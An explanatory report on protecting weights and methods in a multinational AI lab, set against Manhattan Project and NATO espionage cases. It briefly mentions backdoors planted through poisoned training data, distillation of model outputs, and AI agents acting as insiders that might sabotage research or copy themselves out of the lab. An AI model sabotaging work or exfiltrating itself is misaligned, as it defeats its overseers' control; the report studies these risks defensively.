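# Espionage and weight security inside a multinational AI lab

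## What a multinational AI lab must protect, and from whom

A multinational AI lab is an organisation in which several states pool money, computing power and staff to build advanced AI models. Proposals for such a lab vary. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a memo hosted by the University of Oxford, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) argue for a partnership of "bridge powers", their name for mid-sized economies outside the United States and China. They argue largely from cost, putting the hardware for a leading computing cluster at about $3 billion for 2025 and projecting $20.6 billion for 2028. Training a model costs the same however many people later use it, so states can split that bill. A separate proposal, "Intelsat for AGI" (artificial general intelligence), is modelled on the international consortium that ran early communications satellites.

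The states in such a lab may not fully trust one another. The model they build could help any of them break into computer networks, speed up weapons research or gain an economic lead. Each would want to keep it from outsiders and would also worry about what its partners were doing with it. No secret lab of this kind exists among rival states. The closest project, the European Future AI Initiative, is an open-science venture among allies. Anyone designing a secret lab therefore has to draw on older joint projects in fields such as atomic energy, military aircraft and physics, the experience of AI companies, and technical research.

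### Weights, methods and tacit knowledge

A model's weights are the numbers learned in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model and alter it, including by removing its safeguards. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, explains that weights are an attractive target because a thief who has them can skip the expense of developing the model. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, cost an estimated $78 million in computing alone, on top of the data and the research. The thief still needs hardware and the network's architecture (its layout), which the structure of the weights may reveal. RAND put the cost of running the model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments).

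The weights of a large model are huge compared with a stolen document, but they do not take up much storage. Take a model with a trillion parameters (individual weights), each stored in one byte:

10¹² parameters × 1 byte = 10¹² bytes = 1 terabyte

At two bytes per parameter, a common format, a model with one trillion parameters takes up two terabytes, which fits on a single disk of the kind electronics shops sell.

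Sending it over a network is harder, and how much harder depends on the speed of the connection. A connection of one gigabit per second moves a terabyte in about two and a quarter hours, while one held to one megabit per second needs about 93 days. Several security plans therefore cap the rate at which data can leave the machines that hold the weights. RAND lists hardware-enforced caps among its stricter measures. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a task force of AI-company, government and data-centre specialists, puts a physical bandwidth limit around each "weight enclave", an isolated system with direct access to the weights. The limit is meant to prevent theft even if the other defences fail. RAND's experts argued heatedly over such caps. Some thought them very useful and nearly free, and others thought they would fail to stop theft while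 badly hampering legitimate work. A cap also doesn't stop someone from carrying out the disk, so labs need guards and searches as well.

Methods are the training techniques, code, data recipes and experimental results that someone needs to build a comparable model. Bandwidth caps do little to protect them. Fifty pages describing a training recipe might come to 100 kilobytes of text, which would take less than a second to send over the same one-megabit line. Methods may also leave without crossing a network. RAND observes that an architecture can leave "in the mind of an engineer", and that far more employees have to know the architecture than handle the weights. RAND concentrated on weights partly because they are easier to protect. Thiergart and colleagues also count research and software among the assets to defend, if an adversary could use them to develop comparable capabilities.

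Someone who steals methods still has to pay for a training run, so whether methods or weights are the more valuable secret depends on who is stealing. A state with large data centres can use stolen methods to train a model and its successors, while a state without them gains little from methods but a great deal from a finished set of weights. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%. On those figures, the two largest powers would be the most tempted to steal methods, and nearly everyone else would be tempted by the weights.

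A lab's assets also include tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people gain by doing the work and that documents do not fully convey. For example, an engineer who has watched many training runs go wrong learns to tell which faults matter. No lab can lock this knowledge up, because an employee who obeys every security rule for three years and then returns to their home country lawfully takes it with them.

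### Theft and tampering

When someone steals a model, it loses its secrecy. The original is unchanged, but nobody can undo the copying. Tampering damages integrity, because someone changes the model, or the data and code that produce it, and the owners go on using the result. The worst form of tampering for a joint lab would be a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears. Security specialists usually add a third property, availability, which is the owners' ability to use the system.

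RAND's 2024 report covers only theft, while Thiergart and colleagues also cover integrity and availability. They count training data as an asset because an attacker could use it to plant a backdoor, and the model's answers as an asset because a rival could use them for distillation, which means training a second model to copy the first. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) also look beyond theft in *AI Security Priorities*. They asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts what the field should do first. The experts gave their highest importance ranking to a national strategy to deter states from stealing *or sabotaging* critical AI assets.

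In a multinational lab, tampering deserves at least as much attention as theft. A member that already holds a lawful copy of the model has no need to steal it, but has reason to worry about what other members' engineers put into it. The defences also conflict, because preventing theft means letting as few people as possible near the weights and training code, while each member will want its own experts to examine both for tampering.

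### Why a member state is not an ordinary spy

Unlike an outside intelligence service, a member state already has access to the lab by right, and much of what it could do to gather secrets looks the same as ordinary participation.

A member state can place staff in the lab lawfully, usually through secondment, in which a government lends an employee to an organisation and expects that person back. This can give the state access similar to what an intelligence service gets from what RAND calls candidate placement, which means training an agent for years to become a strong applicant for a sensitive job. RAND considers candidate placement much more costly than bribing or pressuring an existing employee, but more effective at securing reliable access. The normal safeguard is a security clearance, a government's formal decision that a person may see secret material. But a secondee's clearance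 would ordinarily come from the government that sent them. That government can vouch that the person is loyal to it, but this doesn't reassure other members who worry about that same government.

A member also votes on the security budget and the rules. RAND advises a company facing state attackers to vet its investors and to let its security team refuse compromises requested by other parts of the organisation. It warns of what it calls organisational leverage, where a seemingly innocent investment or grant is later used to force access. A joint lab's investors are its member states, so it cannot exclude them through vetting, and its security team works for them.

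A company can refuse an outsider who asks to examine its model, but a member state that helped pay for a model may have a right to examine it under the founding treaty. The state often has good reasons to ask, because it needs to know that the model is safe, that the money was spent as intended and that no one has tampered with the weights. An honest inspector would need much the same access for these checks as a spy would ask for.

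### Four threats

Thiergart and colleagues design against an outside state running an operation comparable to 1,000 skilled people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. RAND lists 38 ways such an attacker might reach a model's weights, from unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. A multinational lab would probably offer more openings than a company of the same size, because it would have more sites, suppliers and connected national networks.

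**Member governments** have the lawful access described above, and some also have the resources of a major intelligence service. Unlike an outsider, a member caught stealing could lose its place in the project. How strongly this deters theft depends on whether the other members can detect it and whether they could accept the consequences of expelling the thief.

**Individual staff.** An insider is a person or AI agent with authorised access who could misuse it. Some act for money or out of conviction, and others for a foreign intelligence service, perhaps without knowing it. RAND points out that a recruiter can hide who they work for and pose as someone whose cause the employee already supports. For example, a recruiter might pose as a campaigner for openness to approach an employee who thinks the lab is too secretive. A large share of the damage comes from honest mistakes. Physical methods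 matter as well as digital ones, as a 2026 case at OpenAI involving a recording device shows.

The standard response is compartmentalisation, which means dividing secret work so that each person sees only the part needed for the job. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people authorised to access them falls to the low tens, while others thought such a deep cut was unnecessary or impractical. In a joint lab, dividing a few dozen posts among seven or ten states would leave some states with very few, and a state with nobody inside the innermost compartment would have to rely on the others' accounts of what happens there.

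The definition includes AI agents, and Thiergart and colleagues treat those that might sabotage research or copy themselves out of the lab as a distinct kind of insider. Their first draft, however, contains no measures specific to such agents.

**The host state.** The state where a lab and its data centre are located controls the police, the courts and the power supply. RAND's analysis mostly assumes a foreign attacker working in secret, but it cautions that an organisation will have a significantly harder time if its own country's intelligence services have a history of operating on home soil. In extreme cases, a host state can use military force, as in Myanmar's 2021 coup, when the army sent armed men into data centres across the country and held employees who resisted at gunpoint.

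Ordinary law may matter more than soldiers. Export-control law restricts passing listed goods, software or technical knowledge to foreign states or nationals. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an export-control directive ordering the suspension of Fable 5, a model by the American company Anthropic, within days of its public release, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, reads the directive as a direct expression of the control the United States can exert over any AI lab. The directive targeted a domestic firm, but if a joint lab stood on American soil and no treaty shielded it, the same kind of order could, without any theft, cut the other members off from a model they had helped to pay for.

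Abecassis and colleagues want their partnership to rely as little as possible on data centres that are in non-member states or have foreign owners, which would reduce outsiders' leverage. The lab would still depend on each member to guard the data centres in its jurisdiction.

### How secure today's companies are

The usual scale for weight security comes from RAND's 2024 report. It defines five levels by the attackers that a system could withstand.

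| Level | Attacks the system should withstand | Who that includes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Most professional but opportunistic efforts | Individual professional hackers; capable groups making a low-priority attempt |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Criminal hacking groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state services | Intelligence agencies, including those able to run such operations over 100 times a year |
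| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | The handful of operations those states care about most |

RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. At SL5, the weights must also stay on a completely isolated network except when in production use. RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024. The task force behind the SL5 draft aims to make it possible by 2028 or 2029 for a lab to switch to that level within six months of deciding to.

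RAND's scale needs some care when applied to a joint lab, because its example of an insider, at SL3, is a disgruntled employee. A secondee working for a member's intelligence service has the backing of an SL4 or SL5 attacker as well as authorized access to the lab.

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from spring 2026, appears to be the most recent public attempt to place companies on the scale. It puts leading AI companies at roughly SL3, which means they are not secure against states. This is one author's judgement, not an audit, but the essay gives reasons to doubt that their security is much better. In April 2026, an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model on the day the company launched its limited release. The month before, Anthropic had accidentally exposed the source code of its Claude Code application. However, Anthropic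 has adopted some SL4 measures, such as letting only approved programs run. It also limits outgoing bandwidth, though with network controls rather than the hardware limits RAND recommends.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though RAND counts one leading model, and possibly a second, that leaked irreversibly. The lack of documented thefts is weak evidence of safety, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the public never learns of the vast majority of major state operations they know about.

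Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough for SL5. They propose five tiers of vetting and monitoring, with two people present for the most sensitive work, which they call the closest a private company can feasibly get to government clearance, but they leave open whether labs will need the government's help. Gekker and colleagues conclude that no company can handle state threats alone. In principle, a company in one country can turn to its own government for intelligence and background checks. A multinational lab would have to choose which member country's services to rely on, or persuade several of them to share what they know about one another's citizens.

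### The European Future AI Initiative

On 2 December 2026 Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched a joint AI lab, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). The French presidency's announcement, *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), describes an open, non-profit research lab for work too long-term for venture capital and too demanding in computing power for universities. It starts with more than €1 billion. Private partners, including the German technology company Schwarz Digits and the American chip company AMD, have committed €800 million over five years. The participating states plan to add 100 million hours of processor time a year, equivalent to about 11,400 AI chips running around the clock. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that the lab is expected to start operating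 in the second quarter of 2027.

EFAI avoids most of the security problems of a secret lab because its founders are allies, all members of both the European Union and NATO, and have based it on open science. A lab that publishes its methods gives a spy much less to steal. *Frontier AI initiative*, an earlier comment on the original plan by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), instead described the lab as a place for security-sensitive and dual-use research best done in-house, and warned that its results would make it a lucrative target for espionage and theft. If EFAI takes on such work later, its members will have to decide who among them may see it. Openness also protects less against tampering than against theft. Outsiders can check what a lab publishes, but a contributor could still slip poisoned data into a training run, and anyone who used the resulting model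 would inherit the flaw.

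## The Manhattan Project: Soviet spies and the end of atomic sharing

The Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, is probably the closest precedent for a secret multinational AI lab. Britain and Canada took part, and British scientists worked alongside Americans on the bomb itself. Soviet agents infiltrated the project during the war, and afterwards the United States stopped sharing most of its atomic secrets with its partners. The dates only partly support the common view that the spies caused the end of sharing.

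### Groves's compartments

General Leslie Groves, the army officer in charge, relied on compartmentalisation. Nobody could travel between sites without his permission, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. Workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors.

The rules were looser at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, insisted that the scientists needed weekly meetings to solve hard problems. According to a Department of Energy history, Groves complained that the meetings covered too much of the overall project, and Oppenheimer replied that they were good for morale. They agreed to admit scientists but not technicians. Groves still barred discussion of production schedules and of engineering details at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which enriched uranium, and the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which worked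 on reactors, even though Los Alamos needed this information for its own work.

The Secretary of War had also told Groves to save every day he could, as Groves recalled in testimony to the Atomic Energy Commission in 1954. Anyone on the project who thought something would delay the bomb by even a day had a duty to call him directly. A security rule that slowed the scientists therefore conflicted with Groves's orders.

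### Klaus Fuchs and the British clearance

The most damaging spy, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, came to the Manhattan Project with the British. He had been a communist in Germany before fleeing to Britain in 1933, according to *Klaus Fuchs, atom spy*, the National Archives' summary of the file kept on him by MI5, the British security service. He offered his services to the Soviet Union in 1942, while working on Britain's own bomb project. *‘What did you do to them Klaus?’* (Kassimeris and Price, 2023) recounts that MI5 had concerns about him. Rudolf Peierls, the physicist who had recruited him, vouched for him, and he got his clearance anyway. Wartime Britain cleared a significant number of scientists with communist sympathies whom it would have refused in peacetime.

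Fuchs then went to the United States with the British mission. Britain certified that he could be trusted, and the Americans accepted this without further inquiry, according to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a report to the US Congress. According to the FBI's file on the case, British officials assured Groves that their security service had cleared every member of the mission before the trip, and the project never asked the FBI to investigate any of them. Under an agreement of April 1943, the FBI could not investigate people on the project unless military intelligence asked it to.

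The United States continued to accept British security clearances after the war. In October 1947 a British official wrote to the US Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that had taken over from the army, asking it to clear Fuchs for another visit. The commission did so 16 days later. When officials asked about its policy in February 1950, the commission replied that it accepted British and Canadian clearances "just as they accept ours".

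Compartments did little to limit what Fuchs could see. In New York in 1944, he was one of three Britons with complete access to research on gaseous diffusion, a way of separating the type of uranium needed for a bomb. He moved to Los Alamos that August and stayed until June 1946, working on the first bombs and following early ideas about the hydrogen bomb. The Joint Committee concluded that the project had withheld nothing from him at wartime Los Alamos. He gave the Soviet Union extensive written data on both subjects. According to the Carnegie Corporation of New York's (1995) account of the historian David Holloway's work, Fuchs also supplied a sketch of the bomb with its important dimensions. He also explained implosion, which uses conventional explosives to squeeze nuclear material until it detonates. He kept spying after returning to Britain. In his confession, *Klaus Fuchs confesses*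 (1950), Fuchs dated his last handover to February or March 1949.

Codebreaking and a paper trail eventually exposed Fuchs. American codebreakers deciphered a Soviet cable about a report called MSN-12, which an agent had supplied in June 1944. In August 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission found the report, which Fuchs had written. The FBI then told the British that his name was also in a suspect's notebook from a Canadian spy case and on a list of communists in a captured German document. *A review of Atomic the First War of Physics* (Dombey, 2010) explains that Peierls had also been a plausible suspect. He was innocent, but suspicion followed him for years.

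Even after Fuchs's arrest, the FBI could not question him until 20 May 1950, more than three months later. It complained that the delay had seriously impaired its search for his American contacts. The head of MI5 answered that British law barred an interview until the trial and the appeal period were over, and that a new interrogator might have made Fuchs less willing to talk. When FBI agents met Fuchs, he identified a photograph of his courier, Harry Gold. Britain controlled the investigation because it held Fuchs, even though the United States had borne much of the damage.

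### The spies who came through the American side

American screening missed spies too. David Greenglass, an army machinist at Los Alamos, had joined the Young Communist League in 1938. He worked on moulds for the explosive charges that squeezed the bomb's core. He testified that he passed on sketches of this work, a diagram of the bomb and a list of colleagues who might agree to spy. As a technician, he would have been barred from the weekly scientific meetings, but the Joint Committee noted that he still picked up information far beyond his duties.

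Theodore Hall was a 19-year-old Harvard graduate working on the plutonium bomb. Dombey quotes a Soviet cable from November 1944 that names Hall and reports that he had handed over an account of Los Alamos and its key staff. A cable from May 1945 contains his list of eight project sites. The public did not learn about Hall until the US government released the deciphered cables in 1995.

Oscar Seborer stayed hidden even longer. Klehr and Haynes (2019), in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, identified him from FBI files as the fourth Soviet spy at Los Alamos. The army chose him for his engineering training and sent him to Oak Ridge and then to Los Alamos, where he worked from 1944 to 1946. His family had close ties to American communists and to people in Soviet intelligence. In 1955 a lawyer told an FBI informant that Seborer had handed over "the formula for the 'A' bomb", but this account was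 second-hand, and it is still unclear what Seborer passed on. By 1955 he had been in the Soviet bloc for several years. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The story of Oscar Seborer* still ranks Fuchs as by far the most damaging of the laboratory's wartime spies.

George Koval, an American-born agent of Soviet military intelligence, spied on the Manhattan Project without working at Los Alamos. The army posted him to Oak Ridge in 1944 as a health physics officer, responsible for radiation safety. The job came with top-secret clearance, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. In June 1945 he moved to a laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, that produced polonium for the device that started the bomb's chain reaction. He had free access there too, and passed on details of the polonium work. He also described the layout of both plants, according to a book review published by the CIA (2021). Soviet intelligence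 could hardly have arranged these postings, which the nuclear historian Robert S. Norris calls "just a lucky hit" in Smithsonian Magazine's *George Koval*.

### How much time the Soviet Union saved

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Estimates of how much espionage sped this up range from months to about two years.

The early estimates of how much time the Soviets saved came from Americans close to the project. Earl Long, a chemist who had worked with Fuchs, said that Fuchs knew enough to advance the Soviet timetable by a year, according to The Press' *Official U.S. Discussions* (1950). Gordon Dean, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, put the saving at one to two years in an interview reported in Papers Past's *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. The Joint Committee estimated that Fuchs, Greenglass, the British physicist Alan Nunn May, and Bruno Pontecorvo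 together saved the Soviets at least 18 months. Pontecorvo had worked on the Canadian side of the project and fled to the Soviet bloc in 1950, but the committee could not show that he had spied before then. Its estimate did not count Hall, Koval or Seborer.

The committee's most persuasive argument was that Fuchs's information could help the Soviet Union avoid some costly mistakes. The United States had built three plants to enrich uranium, each using a different process, because it did not know which would work best. Gaseous diffusion turned out to be far superior, and Fuchs knew that process in detail. An AI lab's records of failed experiments could help a rival in the same way, even if the rival never got the weights.

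The figure of 18 months is less convincing. The committee supported it by arguing that the American project would have been at least that far ahead if it had known early in the war what the Soviet Union knew by the end of 1945. This is a guess about the American programme, which had different factories and supplies from the Soviet one, and a stolen design saves little time if a country is still waiting for uranium.

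Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director of the Soviet programme, wrote in a letter at the time that espionage had provided "very important guidelines". Holloway, who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb* after the Soviet Union collapsed, thought the stolen secrets saved months or even years. An essay hosted by the Federation of American Scientists puts the saving at about two years "according to some estimates". Holloway's loose range may be as precise as the evidence allows, since nobody can know how long the Soviet programme would have taken without the stolen information.

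### From the Quebec Agreement to the McMahon Act

President Roosevelt and Prime Minister Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement on 19 August 1943. It set different rules for different kinds of information, as Arneson, in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memo, shows:

- Members of a joint policy committee and their immediate technical advisers could exchange everything.
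- Scientists could exchange research fully with counterparts working on the same part of the project.
- The design, construction and operation of large plants needed separate arrangements, which the committee had to approve.

British scientists gained detailed knowledge of bomb design. Los Alamos National Laboratory lists British mission members who led research groups there, including Otto Frisch and Egon Bretscher. Britain had a weaker claim to information about the plants that produced uranium and plutonium for the bombs, and access to that information became its main dispute with the United States after the war.

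Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in 1944 that full collaboration should continue after Japan's defeat. In November 1945 their successors, Harry Truman and Clement Attlee, joined Canada's prime minister in a statement calling for "full and effective cooperation". Britain and the United States soon disagreed about what this meant. Britain planned to build reactors to make plutonium and wanted American help. American officials were reluctant because Britain would be so exposed in a future war. They also argued that a new agreement might have to be registered with the United Nations, which could upset talks there on international control. Negotiations in the joint committee broke down in the spring of 1946. Truman told Attlee that he understood the promise to cover only basic science, not plant designs.

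Meanwhile, Congress was writing a law on atomic energy. Restricted Data's *Liminal 1946* (2013) describes Senator Brien McMahon's original bill as much freer and less secret than the army's version. More conservative members of Congress then toughened it. The encyclopedia article *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946* notes that they changed the title of one section from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information". Truman signed the bill, usually called the McMahon Act, on 1 August 1946. It severely restricted what American officials could tell any foreign country, including Britain.

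### Whether the spies ended the sharing

Fuchs's spying cannot have prompted the Act, because nobody in Washington or London knew he was a spy until three years later. Nunn May's spying is a more plausible cause. Igor Gouzenko, a Soviet cipher clerk in Ottawa, defected in September 1945 with papers that exposed Nunn May, who confessed in February 1946, while Congress was holding hearings on the bill, and received a ten-year sentence in May. The scandal gave supporters of secrecy a strong example, though the timing alone does not prove that it changed the outcome.

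Nunn May gave away less than Fuchs did. He handed over tiny samples of uranium and a general report on atomic energy. The Joint Committee thought the information more useful than the samples, because he had visited the Chicago laboratory three times and understood some of the problems of making plutonium. Dombey rates the material lower, calling the samples "hardly of major importance" and citing a British history's finding that Nunn May had no contact with weapon information.

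Many legislators also did not know that the McMahon Act broke the Quebec Agreement, which Congress learned of only in 1947, according to the International Churchill Society (2013). McMahon reportedly told Churchill in 1952, "If we had seen this Agreement, there would have been no McMahon Act." He was being generous and may have overstated the point. Truman's officials knew about the agreement and had still refused to share plant designs before the Act passed. Brown, in a history of Anglo-American nuclear cooperation, also finds that the agreement's influence did not survive the war, as new domestic and international concerns took over. Still, the two governments made the arrangement fragile by keeping it secret from their legislatures, since Congress could hardly protect an agreement it did not know about.

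Some sharing returned in January 1948 because the United States wanted uranium. It had been splitting new ore equally with Britain, which was stockpiling more than it needed while the American programme ran short. Under a new arrangement called the *modus vivendi*, the United States got most of the ore and agreed to exchange information in nine areas, as far as its laws allowed. The British wanted more. In August 1949, The Spectator (1949) complained that the Act forbade Americans to send Britain and Canada information that those countries already had. It also reported that Truman had announced talks with both governments.

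Fuchs's arrest in February 1950 halted those talks. Historians differ on how much else it changed. *What's the Context?* (2020), by British government historians, says that the fundamentals of atomic cooperation stayed the same, while Kassimeris and Price describe the effect on relations as hugely damaging. The record partly supports both views. Exchange under the 1948 arrangement continued, but the Fuchs case made it harder to persuade Congress to allow anything broader.

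Britain responded with much more intrusive vetting, but this did not quickly win back American trust. According to the minutes of a meeting between the Atomic Energy Commission and its scientific advisers, Dean reported that Britain now fully investigated the backgrounds of new applicants and had agreed to investigate existing staff, but that exchanges would still be "very difficult" in the political climate. Extensive sharing of weapons information resumed only in 1958, when Congress amended the law and the two countries signed the Mutual Defence Agreement. By then Britain had more to offer in an exchange and already knew more of what the United States had been withholding, since it had tested a hydrogen bomb and its own atomic bomb, which staff returning from the wartime project had helped build.

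### Borrowed vetting and the cost of compartments

When the Americans accepted Britain's clearances, they also accepted British judgements about which risks were worth taking in wartime. Britain told them it had cleared Fuchs but not that it had had doubts about him. In March 1950 the FBI proposed that a foreign government clearing someone should send a written report of its investigation, and that the person should fill in a questionnaire for American investigators. A joint AI lab could ask its members for the same. Members might refuse if the report would reveal informants or surveillance methods. A second check also would not catch everyone, since American checks missed Hall and Koval.

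Britain cleared Fuchs by mistake and had no wish to help the Soviet Union. If a member state deliberately sent a spy to a multinational lab, better paperwork would not help. The other members would need to investigate the person themselves or limit what they could access.

Limits on access hinder research, but nobody measured how much they did so during the Manhattan Project. The best evidence is that Oppenheimer thought open discussion was necessary and Groves allowed it despite disliking it. Stricter compartments probably would not have stopped the worst leaks either. Fuchs needed broad access for his research, and Koval's safety work took him across the divisions that confined other staff. In an AI lab, the engineers who maintain the computing cluster and the people who test models for dangerous abilities may need similarly broad access.

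## NATO: spies who had been vetted by their own states

The United States relied on Britain's assurance about Fuchs as a wartime convenience. NATO, founded in 1949, made this practice permanent. Its members, now 32, share secrets with people whom other governments have vetted, and several of those people have turned out to be spies.

### Common rules, national clearances

NATO writes one set of rules, and each member applies them to its own citizens. The *Directive on Personnel Security* (2020) binds every member and requires a clearance for the top three of NATO's four classification levels.

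| Level | Clearance needed | Minimum period investigators cover* | Longest validity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NATO Restricted | No | – | – |
| NATO Confidential and NATO Secret | Yes | 5 years | 10 years |
| Cosmic Top Secret | Yes | 10 years, or 7 with interviews | 7 years |

*Or back to the person's 18th birthday, if that is more recent.

Every member has a national security authority, the government office responsible for protecting NATO secrets in that country. This office, or another national agency, investigates the country's citizens and decides whether to clear them. For the Confidential and Secret levels, investigators collect a questionnaire from the candidate, check their identity and nationality, and search security and criminal records. For Cosmic Top Secret, they also look into finances, schooling and past jobs, and interview people who know the candidate. Someone with debts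 can still be cleared if nothing else casts doubt on their loyalty. Ministers, members of parliament and judges may not need a clearance, depending on national law.

When someone takes up a NATO post, their home state confirms to NATO that they hold a clearance. The NATO Office of Security in Brussels coordinates the system and inspects how members protect the alliance's information, but it does not vet everyone itself. When an employee's clearance comes up for renewal, the home state can ask the country where the NATO body is based, and any other member state where the employee has lived, to search their records. NATO also sends the home state its own security record on the employee. The home state then decides whether to renew the clearance and notifies NATO.

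States have practical reasons to do their own vetting. It draws on police and intelligence files that a government would hesitate to show to 31 others, and national law limits what officials may do with them. In Estonia, for example, the authorities had to give reasons for refusing a clearance, and the applicant could challenge the decision in court. A central office with the power to refuse clearances would also give foreigners a veto over a country's choice of generals and diplomats.

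Vetting files are useful to spies too, because they record people's weaknesses. Russian intelligence wanted its Estonian agent Herman Simm to answer 60 questions about each possible recruit, on subjects like drinking and gambling, according to Eesti.ca, a news site for Estonians in Canada. A single store of vetting files for the whole alliance would be a tempting target. National vetting avoids that danger, but it makes each member rely on 31 services it does not control, including the weakest.

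### Herman Simm, who guarded NATO's secrets in Estonia

Simm ran the Estonian office responsible for protecting NATO's secrets. He joined the defence ministry in August 1995, after losing his job as head of the national police, and from 1996 he led the units that protected state secrets. He headed the national security authority from June 2004, soon after Estonia joined NATO, until November 2006. In that post he exchanged secret documents with NATO and the European Union and issued the certificates that let other Estonians see them. He then stayed on as an adviser and kept his top-secret access until May 2008. *Estonia, NATO Weigh Damage Done By Russian Mole* (Lobjakas, 2009) quotes an Estonian security official who described him as a "gold-card operative".

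The Estonian Security Police's *Annual Review 2008* dates Simm's spying for Russia's foreign intelligence service from the summer of 1995 to his arrest on 19 September 2008, about 13 years. Investigators found that he had collected at least 24 Estonian state secrets for the Russians and at least 362 classified documents from foreign states and international organisations, about 15 times as many. None of the documents counted were top secret, although his clearance covered top-secret papers. Der Spiegel's *NATO Report Concludes Estonian Spy "Most Damaging in Alliance History"* (2010) reported that a classified 141-page NATO assessment called him the "most damaging" spy in the alliance's history. It also reported that he had betrayed the names of Western spies.

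Estonian investigators failed to discover that Simm had informed for the KGB, the Soviet security service, from 1985 to 1991. The KGB's Estonian branch had left no lists of its officers and agents, and the law gave investigators ten days for the check in 1995. Later checks also found nothing. The Security Police, who were judging their own work, argue that he had not yet been recruited when they checked him in 1995. This fits poorly with their own dates, since the spying began that summer and his access permits started on 29 November. He was already a spy by the time of the later checks.

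Today's rules might not have caught him either. A top-secret investigation in June 2004 that covered only the minimum ten years would have gone back to 1994, three years after he stopped working for the KGB.

Inspection failed as well as vetting. Before Estonia joined NATO, experts examined how it protected state secrets and found that it met the alliance's requirements. No one has shown that they were wrong about the procedures, but Simm, who was punctual and demanding, had spent years running them.

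The trail to Simm started with his Russian handlers. The first, Valeri Zentsov, was a former KGB officer living in Estonia as a businessman. Estonia deported him in 1999 after his residence permit ran out. His replacement, Sergei Yakovlev, posed as a Portuguese citizen and met Simm abroad. According to the Warsaw Institute, a Polish think tank, one of the Russian officers led Western services to Simm. The Security Police thanked members of the public for reporting Yakovlev's attempts to make contacts in Estonia. In February 2009 a court sentenced Simm to 12 and a half years in prison.

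### Rainer Rupp and Georges Pâques

Rainer Rupp, a West German economist, was already a spy when he joined NATO headquarters in 1977. East German intelligence had recruited him nine years earlier, when he was a student. He testified at his trial that for more than a decade he took documents home, photographed them and passed them to the Stasi, the East German security ministry (*Spy Gets 12-Year Term in Germany*, Los Angeles Times, 1994). He told The Berliner in an interview, *The spy who saved the world*, that he could account for papers in his briefcase but not for a camera. As he rose in rank, he began photographing documents in his office instead.

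He delivered at least 1,047 secret documents. East Berlin gave 282 of them its highest rating and shared them with the KGB at once, according to Baltic Worlds, a Swedish scholarly magazine. German prosecutors conceded that his material had been reliable and "always up to date", as The Independent reported.

Rupp's left-wing past was known, but by his account people put it down to youth and assumed he had grown out of it, much as British officials had set aside their doubts about Fuchs. He was caught only because East Germany collapsed. By 1992 NATO was searching for an agent it knew by the code name Topas. Stasi files that had reached the West then provided clues to his identity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Germany Arrests Top NATO Official, British Wife in Spy Case*. German police arrested him in 1993, more than three years after his last delivery.

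Georges Pâques, a French official, spied for even longer. Soviet intelligence recruited him in Algiers during the Second World War. He then worked for several French ministers and in defence posts, and in 1962 he became a deputy head of NATO's press service, which was then in Paris. By then, French vetting had missed nearly two decades of spying inside the French government. Anatoliy Golitsyn, a KGB officer who defected in December 1961, told Western services that Moscow had a source of NATO documents. French counterintelligence investigated the suspects and arrested Pâques in August 1963. A court gave him a life sentence, which was later reduced.

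A defector exposed Pâques, captured files exposed Rupp, and the pursuit of a Russian officer exposed Simm. Routine clearance checks detected none of them. A joint AI lab could not count on similar luck, because it would have no control over when a defector came forward.

### Arrests in 2026

Three more arrests in 2026 involved people with NATO posts or information. The reports describe allegations, and the suspects may be innocent.

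In February, Greek authorities detained an air force officer on spying charges, and local media named China as the recipient, according to AFP's *Greek air force officer detained for spying, with China named by media* (2026). The press reported that he had passed sensitive NATO information. The alleged channel to China had been open for at least 18 months, according to the Greek newspaper Proto Thema. Greek investigators reportedly began watching him after a tip from a foreign intelligence service (To Vima, *High ranking Greek air force officer arrested for espionage*).

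In July, Belgian police arrested a Canadian intern at NATO's European military headquarters on suspicion of spying for a country that officials did not name. They also searched her home and workplace (Robles, 2026, *NATO intern arrested in Belgium over suspected espionage*).

The third suspect, Lieutenant Colonel Brandon Tyner, is an American officer who served at a British-led NATO headquarters in Gloucestershire to which 20 countries are assigned. British police arrested him on 10 November on suspicion of spying for Russia. The Jerusalem Post's *US names officer at NATO headquarters arrested on suspicion of spying*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Tyner had unknowingly talked to British agents in a sting. A NATO official told Miller and Cook (2026, *U.S. soldier accused of spying for Russia identified*) that he was a human resources officer and that it was unclear how much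 intelligence he could see. An American official said no information is believed to have reached Russia, and the Kremlin denies any link to him.

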